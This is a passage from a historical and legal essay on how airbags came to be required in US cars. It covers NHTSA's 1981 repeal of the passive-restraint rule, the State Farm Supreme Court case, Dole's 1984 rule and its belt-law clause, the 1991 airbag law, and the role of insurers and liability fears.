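Raymond Peck, a lawyer who had briefed the new administration on regulatory procedure, took over NHTSA and wrote the first draft of the repeal himself while on vacation in Colorado. He told Albaum the decision was his alone. His senior staff opposed it, and Michael Finkelstein, who ran rulemaking, recalled telling him in strong language how stupid it was. Peck may well have received no instructions, but he hardly needed any. The White House budget office cleared the repeal within about a day, and the official responsible told Albaum he had reviewed it only cursorily because he knew the President was skeptical of the rule.

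Peck announced the repeal on 23 October 1981. He did not dispute that airbags worked. NHTSA's argument, in the notice published six days later, ran as follows:

1. Carmakers would put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of those belts would be detachable.
2. Once a person unfastens such a belt, it is the same as an ordinary one, and has to be fastened by hand.
3. Belt use had fallen from about 20% in 1977 to 11%. It would have to rise by 13 points, to 24%, for the benefits to justify the cost.
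4. The agency could not reliably predict a rise of even five points.
5. The rule would cost about $1 billion a year, or an average of $89 a car, including $15 for extra fuel. Without a reliable benefit that cost was unreasonable, so the rule was not "practicable" under the 1966 Act.

The agency estimated that the rule would save 8,750 lives a year if belt use reached 60%. If the benefit grows in proportion to belt use, a 13-point rise would save about 2,300 lives a year and a five-point rise about 900.

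NHTSA also considered requiring belts that people could not detach. It rejected them because many people had an irrational fear of being trapped in a crash, the belts might make it harder to get out of the car, and Congress might object to them as it had to the interlock. The agency predicted that some owners would cut automatic belts out of their cars, and that an expensive rule with little effect would turn the public against later safety measures. It did not discuss requiring airbags.

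Within hours of the announcement, carmakers began to dismantle their passive restraint programs. They had already spent about 35% of the $550 million they had budgeted for equipment.

### The appeals court

State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of insurers challenged the repeal, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in 1982. Judge Mikva accepted the agency's forecast that carmakers would use detachable belts, but rejected its conclusion. NHTSA had asked whether the evidence showed that belt use would rise by 13 points. Mikva thought the agency needed some evidence that belt use would not rise that much, because it was abandoning a rule it had once found effective, and he found "not one iota" of such evidence.

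He also criticized the agency for letting the carmakers' plans define the problem. The rule required protection that worked without action by the occupant. He reasoned that if detachable belts were no better than ordinary ones, they did not comply with the rule, so their failure was no reason to repeal it. The agency had carefully studied a different order for the phase-in and an exemption for the middle seat, but it had not properly analyzed a rule that allowed only continuous belts, a rule that allowed only airbags, or a return to Coleman's demonstration. Judge Harry Edwards agreed that the repeal was unlawful, but he relied on the lack of evidence about belt use rather than the neglected alternatives.

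Mikva examined the repeal more strictly than usual because Congress had several times declined to overturn the rule and had nearly strengthened it in 1980. He gave NHTSA 30 days to propose a schedule for reconsidering. In October 1982 the agency told the court that carmakers could not comply before September 1985, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case the next month.

### *State Farm* in the Supreme Court

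Rex Lee, the government's lawyer, defended the repeal before the U.S. Supreme Court on 26 April 1983. According to the transcript of the argument in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (1983), he said that nobody could know how many people would use detachable belts, so whoever had to prove the point would lose. He thought it wrong to put that burden on an agency merely because it had once adopted a rule. He also pointed out that only the agency, not Congress, had ever required passive restraints, and that the agency could reverse its decision. Lloyd Cutler, for the carmakers, added that NHTSA had not asked for comments on an airbag-only rule, so it could not have adopted one without a new round of consultation.

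The decision came on 24 June. Justice White, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), began with the test a court should use. The carmakers wanted the lenient one that applies when an agency declines to make a rule. White answered that the 1966 Act treats "revoking" a standard like "establishing" one, so both are subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test by which courts ask whether an agency gave adequate reasons for a decision. Under this test a court may not replace the agency's judgment with its own. But the agency must look at the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. White wrote that a decision would normally fail if the agency:

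- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence; or
- gave one too implausible to be a matter of expertise or a difference of opinion.

A court also has to judge the agency by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones that lawyers think of later.

White did not adopt Mikva's stricter scrutiny. He wrote that bills Congress had failed to pass could not change the test, and that some of the votes, such as the House's in 1979, had gone against the rule.

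All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted unlawfully by not considering a rule that required airbags. Even if the agency was right about detachable belts, it could have stopped carmakers from using them to comply and required airbags, which it still said were effective. White noted that "not one sentence" of NHTSA's statement discussed the option. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against it, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash, but NHTSA had not given those reasons itself.

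White wrote that agencies do not have to consider every conceivable alternative, but that NHTSA should have considered airbags because the existing rule already allowed them and the agency had found in 1977 that they were worth their cost.

The Court split 5 to 4 on detachable belts. White rejected Mikva's view that an agency needs direct evidence before it can repeal a rule, because serious uncertainty can be enough if the agency explains it. But he found that NHTSA had overlooked an important difference between ordinary belts and detachable automatic ones. A person has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone disconnects it, so forgetful or lazy people would tend to keep using it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least some of the time, and they were the people most likely to leave an automatic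 belt in place.

The available figures supported him, although they had a serious limitation:

| Car | Drivers using ordinary belts | Drivers using automatic belts | Interlock on the automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | 34% | 84% | Yes |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 34% | 72% | Yes |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 31% | 70% | No |

NHTSA argued that these figures were weak evidence about a nationwide requirement, because of the interlocks and because the owners were unusual. The point about owners is a good one, since even drivers with ordinary belts in these cars wore them about three times as often as the national average. The point about interlocks is weaker, because use was almost as high in the 1980 Chevettes, which General Motors sold without them. White left it to the agency to decide how far the surveys applied to other cars, but he thought that even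 without the surveys it had to explain why occasional belt users would not wear the new belts more often.

Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the explanation was good enough. In their view, NHTSA had admitted that belt use would probably rise, judged the rise too small to be worth the cost, and reasonably set aside surveys of people who chose to buy the equipment. But Rehnquist agreed with White that the agency should have explained why it dropped the option of continuous belts. The justices were therefore unanimous that the agency owed an explanation for both airbags and continuous belts, the two devices that would have worked without a buckle.

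Rehnquist also wrote that the agency's change of view appeared to follow from the other party's victory in the presidential election, and that this was a legitimate reason to reassess a rule's costs and benefits. In his view, officials in one administration may take public resistance more seriously than their predecessors did, as long as they obey the law as Congress wrote it. White did not deny any of this, but wrote that an agency changing course must supply a reasoned analysis.

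White had a slightly better argument than Rehnquist about detachable belts. NHTSA's own surveys had found that more people left their belts off because they forgot or found them a nuisance than because they objected to wearing them, and the agency did not mention those surveys when it explained the repeal. But Rehnquist was right that courts usually leave forecasts of human behavior to agencies.

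### How courts apply the test now

The 1983 decision is still the leading statement of the test, but the Supreme Court has since made it easier for agencies to change course. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it held that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that it is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the Court accepted that an administration's priorities may influence a decision, much as Rehnquist had argued, but rejected the stated reason as contrived.

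The Supreme Court deferred to agencies in two cases in 2025. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, it unanimously rejected a claim that the Food and Drug Administration had unlawfully changed its position on applications to sell flavored e-cigarettes. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about the environmental review of a railway, it told judges to ask only whether an agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. A repeal like the one in 1981 would probably still fail on airbags, because NHTSA gave no explanation for dropping them. The Court might well decide the question of detachable belts, on which it split 5 to 4, differently today.

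### What the agency still had to decide

The Supreme Court required NHTSA only to consider mandating airbags and to give adequate reasons if it rejected the option. It did not order airbags or any other passive restraint, though White wrote that requiring airbags would be the logical response to the faults of detachable belts. The justices set aside Mikva's judgment and sent the case back to the agency. They allowed it to suspend the 1977 rule in the meantime, and Rehnquist noted that it could repeal the whole rule again if it had a rational explanation.

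The Department of Transportation suspended the requirement for a year and published a new proposal in October 1983, which led to a new rule in 1984. When the proposal was published, nearly seven years had passed since Coleman's decision, and no passive restraint requirement had taken effect.

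## What put airbags into every new car between 1984 and 1998?

Elizabeth Dole became Transportation Secretary early in 1983, while the Supreme Court was still considering the 1981 repeal. After the ruling in *State Farm* that June, she had to decide what to do with a rule that the White House disliked. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed regulations for the White House budget office, believed the department could still repeal the rule if it gave better reasons. Dole's general counsel, James Burnley, thought *State Farm* had made a repeal too hard to justify. Burnley told Albaum that Dole also did not want a country full of automatic belts, because people could easily disable them, and that she "personally wanted to see bags out there".

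Her department heard 152 witnesses and received more than 6,000 comments. Almost every carmaker wanted it to drop passive restraints and rely on state belt laws. Ford proposed a trial in which each company would put passive restraints in 5% of its cars for four years. Ford also said airbags could save lives, and Diane Steed, the new head of NHTSA, later said this had mattered to the decision.

Dole's staff then settled on having the department require passive restraints unless enough states passed seat belt laws. Forty-seven states had passed laws on child seats, so belt laws no longer looked hopeless, and they would protect people in old cars as well as new ones.

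### The July 1984 rule

*Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole* (Dole, 1984) announced the rule on 11 July. Carmakers had to put passive restraints for the driver and right front passenger in 10% of the cars they built from 1 September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% from September 1988, and every car from 1 September 1989. They could use any device that passed the crash test, including a detachable automatic belt.

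Dole added an incentive for airbags. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars. A company building a million cars a year could therefore meet the first quota with 100,000 cars that had automatic belts, or with about 67,000 that had driver airbags. But those 67,000 cars still needed a passive restraint for the passenger, and this requirement soon caused trouble.

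After *State Farm*, Dole had to explain why she did not require airbags. She gave two main reasons, cost and public opinion, which the D.C. Circuit later reviewed in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986). The department expected airbags to add $320 to the price of a car. Replacing them after a crash would cost about $800, so some owners would never do it. Few people seemed willing to pay more than $400 for airbags. The department thought fears about the inflator's chemicals and accidental firing were largely unfounded, but that they would be easier to overcome if buyers had a choice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Patricia M. Wood, et al., Petitioners v. General Motors Corporation*, a later Supreme Court brief, Dole also wanted a mix of devices on the road so that the agency would have better data for future decisions.

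The most disputed part of the rule was the clause that could cancel it. If states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by 1 April 1989, the requirement would disappear. In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), the published rule, the department argued that well-enforced belt laws would bring the greatest benefits soonest, at almost no extra cost. Its estimates of the lives each policy would save, compared with ordinary belts at the 12.5% rate of use then current, were:

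| Policy | Belt use assumed | Extra lives saved per year (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Airbags in every car, with lap and shoulder belts | 12.5% | 6,830 |
| Automatic belts in every car | 20% | 750 |
| Automatic belts in every car | 70% | 6,270 |
| Belt laws in every state | 40% | 3,220 |
| Belt laws in every state | 70% | 6,720 |

Belt laws that got 70% of people to buckle up would save about as many lives as airbags. But the clause required laws for only two-thirds of the population. If deaths are spread evenly across the country, those laws would save between about 2,100 and 4,500 lives a year, well below the figure for airbags. Most carmakers planned to install automatic belts instead, and the laws compared much better with those if people unfastened them.

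### How the clause spread belt laws

Insurers and consumer groups called the clause the "trapdoor". Belt laws in the 16 most populous states would have been enough to trigger it, and carmakers set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby states for those laws.

To count toward canceling the federal rule, a belt law had to set a fine of at least $25, excuse people only for medical reasons, and allow courts to reduce the damages paid to injured people who had not worn belts. Supporters of passive restraints realized that a law that failed any of these conditions would increase belt use without helping to cancel the rule, so they began lobbying for such laws too. Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council said openly that its bills would include language showing that they did not aim to overturn the federal rule.

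States compromised in different ways. New Jersey capped its fine at $20, and its police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another reason. Illinois barred courts from reducing damages. Missouri set a $5 penalty, according to LSU Law. At the suggestion of State Farm's lawyers, California's legislature wrote its law to lapse immediately if the department counted it toward cancellation. The department refused to say whether any particular law qualified, which kept both sides lobbying.

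Only New York had a belt law when Dole announced her rule. By November 1985, 16 states had one, and the number reached 27 before Nebraska and Massachusetts repealed theirs. Too few people lived in states whose laws met the conditions, so the April 1989 deadline passed almost unnoticed and the requirement for all 1990 cars stood.

In NHTSA's surveys of 19 cities, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987 and 51% in 1991. Automatic belts contributed to that rise, but Albaum knew of no objective analysis that separated their effect from that of belt-use laws. In 1987, 77% of drivers with non-motorized three-point automatic belts wore them, far above the general rate. This was consistent with Justice White's argument about inertia, on which the Supreme Court had split, but the figure had fallen by 1991.

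The flaws in the laws made them less effective. By the end of 1986, only 8 of 25 states with belt laws let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, and belt use tended to fall back after an initial jump. Burnley later said the lobbying strategy dismayed him and Dole because they had written the conditions to make the laws enforceable. But state legislatures had rejected belt laws for more than a decade, and stricter bills might also have failed.

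### The 1986 court challenge

State Farm, other insurers and New York State sued over the clause. In September 1986, shortly after the phase-in began, Judge Kenneth Starr of the D.C. Circuit held that the challenge was not "ripe", meaning that it concerned an event that might never happen. Twenty states with 60% of the population had belt laws, but apparently none met the clause's conditions. If cancellation ever came close, the insurers could return to court.

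The insurers said the clause was already doing harm because it discouraged carmakers from developing passive restraints and made it risky to lobby for strong belt laws. Starr answered that carmakers had to start building the devices that month anyway, and that uncertainty about lobbying strategy was not a concrete injury.

The court did decide New York's separate claim that Dole should have required airbags or belts that people could not detach. It accepted cost and public reaction as valid reasons for her choice. She had cited surveys suggesting that 10 to 20% of people would cut a belt they could not unfasten. Judge Mikva, who had written the 1982 opinion against the repeal, dissented in part. He objected that the department's fifty-page rule had one sentence on the option of having both belt laws and passive restraints.

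The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987. Because Dole had explained her refusal to require airbags, it passed the same test that Peck's repeal had failed.

### Ford and the driver-only allowance

The condition about passengers made airbags awkward for carmakers to adopt. Passenger airbags were not ready, partly because they might injure children close to the dashboard. A company that put an airbag in the steering wheel therefore also had to design an automatic belt for the passenger, whereas using automatic belts on both sides required only one new system.

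In October 1984, Ford asked NHTSA to accept cars with a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt. The agency agreed in August 1985, but only for the phase-in, and each of these cars counted toward the quota as one car instead of one and a half. Ford planned to meet most of its early quota with motorized belts, which added about $150 to the cost of a car.

Early in 1986 Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, told Steed that the company did not have enough engineers to finish the passenger airbag and redesign all its cars by the 1990 model year. If the allowance ended on schedule, he said, airbags would disappear. Steed feared that an extension would seem to undermine the rule and suggested that Maugh talk to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's board decided to support Ford. Albaum sat on that board, so he is describing a decision he took part in.

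Ford petitioned for more time in June 1986, citing unsolved problems with the passenger bag, including an igniter that had to work in the cold and the danger to children. In return, it expected to put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars for the 1990 model year. Ford estimated that occupants would have to wear belts in at least 60% of cars to achieve a similar benefit.

Joan Claybrook, the former head of NHTSA, and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety thought Ford could afford the engineering and was exaggerating the difficulties to save money. Porsche was already selling a 1987 sports car with airbags for both the driver and the front passenger, which gave their suspicion some support. But an expensive car built in small numbers was weak evidence that Ford could equip millions of family cars.

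In March 1987 the department extended the allowance to 1 September 1993. Until then, a company could meet the whole requirement by putting an airbag in the steering wheel and keeping the passenger belt it already made. Passengers who did not buckle up would go without automatic protection for longer, but drivers accounted for almost three-quarters of front-seat deaths, so the allowance kept most of the potential benefit.

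Automatic belts still cost less to make than airbags, but buyers did not like them. In a 1986 national survey for NHTSA, 60% of people preferred ordinary belts to automatic ones. General Motors, which had planned to rely on automatic belts, said that with the extension it would build half a million cars with driver airbags by the 1990 model year.

### From luxury option to standard equipment

In 1984 Mercedes-Benz became the first company to offer airbags in the United States since General Motors stopped in 1976, according to *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004). The option sold out, and by the 1986 model year driver airbags were standard on every Mercedes sold in the country. But Mercedes buyers were wealthy and unusually interested in safety, and 53% of Mercedes drivers wore their belts at least sometimes.

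The federal government helped create a second market. Raymond Peck, who had repealed the rule in 1981, believed airbags worked but that the 1966 Act did not let him require a particular device. He used persuasion and federal contracts to keep the airbag industry in business, and the government bought Ford Tempos with driver airbags for its own fleet.

Ford then offered the airbag to the public in the 1986 Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz for about $800. Few people wanted it at that price, and by February 1987 Ford had sold 455 Tempos and 294 Topazes with airbags. Donald Petersen, the company's chief executive, urged dealers in a letter to support the program, and in May Ford temporarily cut the price to $295. As in the 1970s, customers had to special-order the airbag from unenthusiastic dealers.

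The largest change was making airbags standard equipment instead of an option. In May 1988 Lee Iacocca, then head of Chrysler, announced that the company would do this for driver airbags. In 1971, as president of Ford, he had complained to Nixon about the cost of safety rules, and he had repeated his opposition to airbags in his autobiography. Chrysler joked about the reversal in full-page newspaper advertisements: "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" By 1990 he was calling airbags "the most important safety advancement since four-wheel brakes", according to Invention & Technology.

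When Iacocca changed his mind in 1988, Chrysler could no longer sell 1990 cars with ordinary belts alone, so he was choosing between airbags and automatic belts. Ford responded to Chrysler within a month by promising airbags for both front seats as standard equipment in the 1989 Lincoln Continental. Abeles also mentions the theory that American companies used airbags to distinguish their cars from Japanese ones. In the 1990 model year, a third of the cars that American companies sold in the United States had airbags, compared with 6% of the cars from Japanese companies.

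On 12 March 1990, two 1989 Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop near Culpeper, Virginia, at a combined speed of 70 mph. One driver, Priscilla Vansteelant, was wearing a seat belt and the other, Ronald Woody, was not, but both walked away with minor injuries. Invention & Technology describes it as the first recorded collision between two cars in which airbags protected both drivers. The story was persuasive on television, though one crash could not show how often airbags saved lives. Chrysler built an advertising campaign around the crash, and Helen Petrauskas, Ford's safety executive, thought news stories like this one created more demand than any company's marketing.

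Airbags spread quickly after that:

| Model year | New cars with a driver airbag | New cars that also had a passenger airbag |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | More than 500,000 | – |
| 1990 | 27% (about 2.3 million) | 149,000 |
| 1992 | About half | – |
| 1994 | 91% of models | 63% of models |
| 1995 | Almost all | 90% |

Japanese companies caught up by 1992, when 54% of the cars they sold in the United States had airbags, compared with 49.5% for American companies. Passenger airbags became much more common after the driver-only allowance ended in September 1993. Carmakers then needed a passive restraint on the passenger side as well, and most chose a second airbag.

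### The 1991 law

The 1984 rule did not cover light trucks (vans, pickups and utility vehicles), although Americans bought about 5 million of them a year in the late 1980s. In March 1991 NHTSA extended the passive protection requirement to them in stages, starting with the 1995 model year, and again allowed detachable automatic belts.

Four senators had already introduced a bill to require airbags by name in both cars and light trucks. They argued mainly that airbags were clearly better than automatic belts, especially detachable ones. One sponsor was Brock Adams, who had issued the 1977 rule as Transportation Secretary and now represented Washington State. The carmakers' association did not object to the bill's aim, but it asked for more time and for a performance standard that didn't name a technology. Congress gave carmakers more time but still required airbags specifically.

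President George H. W. Bush signed the provision on 18 December 1991 as part of the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a $155 billion transportation law. Abeles gives the following deadlines:

| Built from | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 September 1996 | At least 95% of each company's cars must have airbags and ordinary lap and shoulder belts for the driver and right front passenger |
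| 1 September 1997 | All cars must have them |
| 1 September 1997 | At least 80% of each company's light trucks must have airbags and belts, though a driver airbag with a crash-tested passenger belt is enough |
| 1 September 1998 | All light trucks must have airbags and belts for both seats |

The airbag requirement covered every car from the 1998 model year and every light truck from the 1999 model year. The airbags still had to pass a crash test, so part of the old performance standard remained in force.

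For cars, the law mostly required what companies were already doing, since almost all new cars had driver airbags by the 1995 model year. It probably changed more for trucks. In 1995, 85% of new light trucks had a driver airbag, but only 18% had a passenger airbag. The law also prevented any company from going back to automatic belts in its cheapest models.

### Buyers or regulators?

Economists and Albaum disagree about why airbags spread so fast. Mannering and Winston argue in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (1995) that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and became more willing as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. In their view, the market worked efficiently, and the episode casts doubt on the value of safety regulation.

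Much of the evidence fits the first part of this argument. The 1984 rule allowed automatic belts, which were cheaper, yet companies abandoned them for airbags. Most new cars had passenger airbags before the law required them. In 1980s polls, fewer than 10% of new car buyers ranked safety first among a car's qualities, compared with about a third in the polls that Abeles cites for the later 1990s. Volvo and other companies then added side airbags, which the law did not require.

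Albaum replies that this argument leaves out how the airbag survived until buyers wanted it. In 1981, carmakers planned to put airbags in less than 1% of new cars. Airbags had sold poorly as an option at General Motors in the 1970s and for Mercedes in Europe in the early 1980s, and they sold no better in Ford's Tempos in 1987. Federal purchases, the extra credit and the driver-only allowance kept suppliers in business through those years. The Culpeper crash became news because Chrysler had made airbags standard in cars that would soon have needed some passive restraint anyway.

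The rule also changed what buyers were choosing between. In 1975, a customer could choose between a car with an airbag and a cheaper car without one. By 1990, the alternative was often an automatic belt that the customer disliked and still had to pay for. Buyers were willing to pay for airbags under those conditions, but that does not show they would have paid as much if they could have kept their ordinary belts at no extra cost.

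Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, had already examined poor information and costs that fall on other people as possible reasons an unregulated market might supply too little protection. Mannering and Winston argue that better information helped to solve the first problem in the 1990s, but much of that information came from crashes of cars that companies had built with the rule in mind. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, later found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire airbags. This is further evidence of demand, but it also suggests that a purely voluntary market would have reached careless drivers last, which was Haddon's original reason for preferring passive protection.

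Europe is the closest comparison, because governments there did not require airbags. European car magazines began promoting them around 1990. By 1993, airbags were an important selling point in Germany, Britain and other northern countries, but drew little interest in Italy, Spain or much of France. By 1995, the industry expected 40 to 50% of new European cars to have driver airbags and about 25% to have passenger airbags.

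Airbags spread across much of Europe without a mandate, which is a point in favor of Mannering and Winston's side. But Europeans became interested only after American drivers had tested airbags widely, and Abeles found that the cost fell dramatically as production grew. Airbags were also in only about half of new European cars in the year they reached almost all new American ones. Some of that gap may exist because most people in northern Europe already wore seat belts, so an airbag offered them less. The European evidence therefore supports Albaum on how the market began and Mannering and Winston on how it grew. American regulation probably brought airbags to the mass market years earlier than buyers alone would have, but buyers are the main reason carmakers met the passive-restraint rule with airbags instead of automatic belts.

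## How much did lawsuits and insurers matter?

Insurers pay most of the medical and repair bills after a crash, so they had money at stake in the airbag dispute from the start. Carmakers worried that an airbag might make them liable for injuries that a seat belt would not. From the 1980s they also faced claims that a car without airbags was defective.

### Why insurers took a side

The car insurance industry hired William Haddon in 1969, after he left the federal safety agency, to turn the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety into a research and publicity organization. For the next few years, Allstate did most of the insurers' campaigning on airbags. In 1974, when Gregory proposed his passive restraint rule, the overwhelming majority of the industry supported such a rule for the first time.

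Albaum, who was on the institute's board at the time, attributes the change mainly to financial pressure on the companies. Inflation was driving up the cost of repairs and medical care. The oil embargo had reduced driving and deaths, and state insurance regulators argued that insurers were enjoying a windfall and should cut premiums. In January 1974 federal price controllers froze car insurance premiums until 17 March. Insurers that could not raise prices had to cut costs, and claims were their largest cost. Haddon and Donald Schaffer, Allstate's general counsel, persuaded the other companies that passive restraints would reduce claims. Insurers pushed for stronger bumpers for the same reason.

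Allstate had started earlier and did more than other insurers. It ran about 450 Ford and General Motors cars with airbags in its fleet, and in 1974 it arranged to add 75 smaller Volvos. It advertised airbags on television and in national magazines and newspapers. Eight days after the House voted for Wyman's amendment in August 1974, Allstate ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* about James Jonas, a doctor who believed that airbags had saved him and his wife in a high-speed collision with a pickup. He had a sprained wrist and she had a hairline fracture of the pelvis, while the people in the pickup were seriously injured.

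Schaffer was also blunt with the carmakers. "Somebody is surely kidding," he said at an engineering conference in 1972, pointing out that none of them planned to fit passive restraints as standard in 1974 and 1975 cars, although no belt supplier or carmaker thought that belts could meet the rule's injury limits.

Haddon's institute supplied films, surveys and statistics. At Gregory's 1975 meeting it showed films of barrier crashes at more than 35 mph, in which airbags restrained the dummies, while dummies without airbags hit the dashboard. In another test, hard braking threw adult dummies forward before a 19 mph crash, and the airbags pushed them back into position. That film countered one objection about out-of-position occupants, but it did not cover the case of a small child standing at the dashboard.

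The surveys were less convincing. In 1976 Haddon reported that about 80% of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that needed no action from them and would pay $12 a month for it. That would pay off a $190 airbag in 16 months. General Motors had just offered airbags for three model years at about that price or somewhat more, and fewer than one buyer in 200 had chosen them.

It is hard to find a decision that the institute's statistics changed. In 1976, Coleman raised his estimate of airbag effectiveness in response to insurance industry figures, but still refused to require airbags. Adams did require passive restraints in 1977, but he set aside the institute's study as too narrow and the General Motors study because it rested on the judgments of the company's own employees.

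### What was a 30% discount worth?

In September 1973 Allstate offered a 30% discount for cars with airbags. Nationwide, another large insurer, followed in 1975. The discounts applied only to medical payments and no-fault coverage, which pay for injuries to people in the insured car regardless of who caused the crash. They did not apply to the rest of the bill, such as coverage for liability or damage to the car.

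Whether the discount could repay the price of an airbag depended on how much the owner paid for those coverages. If the car lasts ten years and the owner could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, a saving of one dollar a year is worth about $6.14 on the day of purchase. On those assumptions, the break-even points are:

| Estimated price of front airbags | Saving needed each year | Yearly medical and no-fault premium at which a 30% discount gives that saving |
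|---|---|---|
| $112 (Department of Transportation, 1977) | $18 | $61 |
| $193 (General Motors, 1977) | $31 | $105 |
| $235 (Ford, 1977) | $38 | $127 |
| $320 (NHTSA, 1984) | $52 | $174 |

An owner who paid $50 a year for these coverages would have saved $15 a year, worth about $92 over the life of the car. That would have covered most of the government's 1977 price for an airbag but well under half of Ford's. The owner also had to pay for the airbag at once and wait years for the savings. General Motors put its airbags on sale four months after Allstate announced its discount, and the poor sales suggest the discount persuaded few people.

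Insurers expected to save more if every car had airbags. Nationwide put the saving at $32.50 a car, and in 1977 the Department of Transportation treated that as enough to cover the cost of the airbags. If that is a yearly figure, as the department's reasoning implies, it is worth about $200 over ten years, slightly more than General Motors' price for airbags and less than Ford's. In 1983 NHTSA estimated more cautiously that airbags would save between $72 and $215 in insurance over ten years, depending on how well they worked, compared with a price of $320.

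Insurers wanted a requirement, and did not rely on discounts, partly because the insurer of a car with an airbag does not always get the savings. An airbag protects the people in its own car, but if another driver causes the crash, that driver's insurer may have to pay for their injuries. The saving then goes to that insurer, so the company that insures the car with the airbag cannot pass it on to its own customers as a discount. If every car had airbags, all insurers would gain.

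State Farm, which led the court fight over the 1981 repeal, gave no airbag discount. It said it based discounts on its own claims data, and too few cars had airbags to show how much they saved. NHTSA's lawyers cited this in court to argue that the agency was no more uncertain about passive restraints than State Farm was. The company replied that it was confident claims would fall but could not yet say by how much. At a hearing in 1983, Barry Felrice, a senior NHTSA official, asked why the agency should base a national rule on data too limited to support a discount. State Farm answered only that other insurers were giving one.

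Claims data justified some of this caution. In 1977 the institute's data affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found that Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts had 24% fewer no-fault injury claims than those with ordinary belts. Two years later, with more data, it found only a slight difference in those claims and no real difference in medical payments. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) describes a 1995 study by the economists Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner, who found that 1989 to 1993 model-year cars with airbags had higher injury and collision claims than those without. Peterson attributed this to drivers taking more risks when they feel safer. Riskier drivers may also have been more likely to choose cars with airbags. Either way, insurers could not count on the savings they had predicted in the 1970s.

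The data affiliate influenced the market differently, through the injury claims it had published by make and model for years. In January 1982 General Motors advertised that it built 15 of the 19 cars with the best records, the first time an American carmaker had used the figures in mass advertising.

### The insurers' private interest

Economists have long suspected that companies support regulations that profit them. Bruce Yandle called this idea "bootleggers and Baptists" before he and Robert Kneuper wrote about insurers and airbags in *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994). Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops closed. On this account, a regulation does best when it has both kinds of supporter. In the airbag dispute, public health researchers and consumer groups would be the Baptists and insurers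 the bootleggers.

Insurers had a financial motive, as Albaum, himself an insurance officer, acknowledges. Don McHugh, State Farm's general counsel, had to persuade the chief executive, Ed Rust, to challenge the 1981 repeal. McHugh argued that the rule would save lives and save State Farm money.

It is less clear how much money insurers stood to gain. When claims fall, insurers keep the savings until competitors and state regulators push premiums down, and then most of the gain goes to customers. Because insurers earn a margin on premiums, the industry might even shrink if crashes became much cheaper. Insurers' financial interest was therefore strongest in periods like 1974, when their costs were rising faster than the prices they could charge.

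The comparison with bootleggers is also limited, because bootleggers profited when the ban failed to stop people drinking, while an insurer would gain from airbags only if they reduced the cost of injuries. Insurers' financial motive was a reason to check their statistics, some of which the government rejected, but it does not show that the rule was bad.

### The insurers' lawsuit

The insurers' most important act was to sue over the 1981 repeal. They had informally divided their work, with Allstate leading on airbags and State Farm on bumpers, so Allstate was the obvious company to bring the case. But its chairman, Archie Boe, did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. State Farm, which was much less committed to airbags, brought it instead, and its law firm, Arnold and Porter, ran the case.

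The insurers also supplied the argument that eventually won. State Farm argued in its petition that NHTSA had ignored other technologies that would have met the rule's goal. The National Association of Independent Insurers went further in a separate brief, arguing that the repeal was flawed because the agency had not even considered requiring airbags alone. NHTSA did not address that point in its reply brief. In *State Farm*, all nine justices agreed that the agency's failure to consider an airbag-only requirement made the repeal unlawful.

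Someone else might have sued if the insurers had not, since Ralph Nader and the Center for Auto Safety had challenged the 1977 rule in the same court. But the insurers could pay for a long case against the government and the carmakers, and it was hard to dismiss State Farm's executives as enemies of business. The suit is the clearest documented case of insurers changing what carmakers had to do, and it did so through the regulator. No comparable evidence shows that an insurance discount led any company to install airbags.

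### Why carmakers feared being sued over airbags

If a person is hurt while not wearing a seat belt, the manufacturer can say that it supplied the protection and the person did not use it. A passive restraint such as an airbag removes that defense, because an airbag can fail to inflate, or inflate at the wrong time, without any mistake by the occupant. A commentary published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, lists lawsuits over airbags that did not inflate among the industry's reasons for resisting them.

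The fear of lawsuits was realistic. By April 1976 General Motors had faced five product liability suits over the roughly 10,000 airbag cars it had sold. Some of the suits concerned the six bags that had gone off without a crash. Three of those bags went off in service garages, one because of a fire, one because of a worn wire and one because of poor quality control on a sensor.

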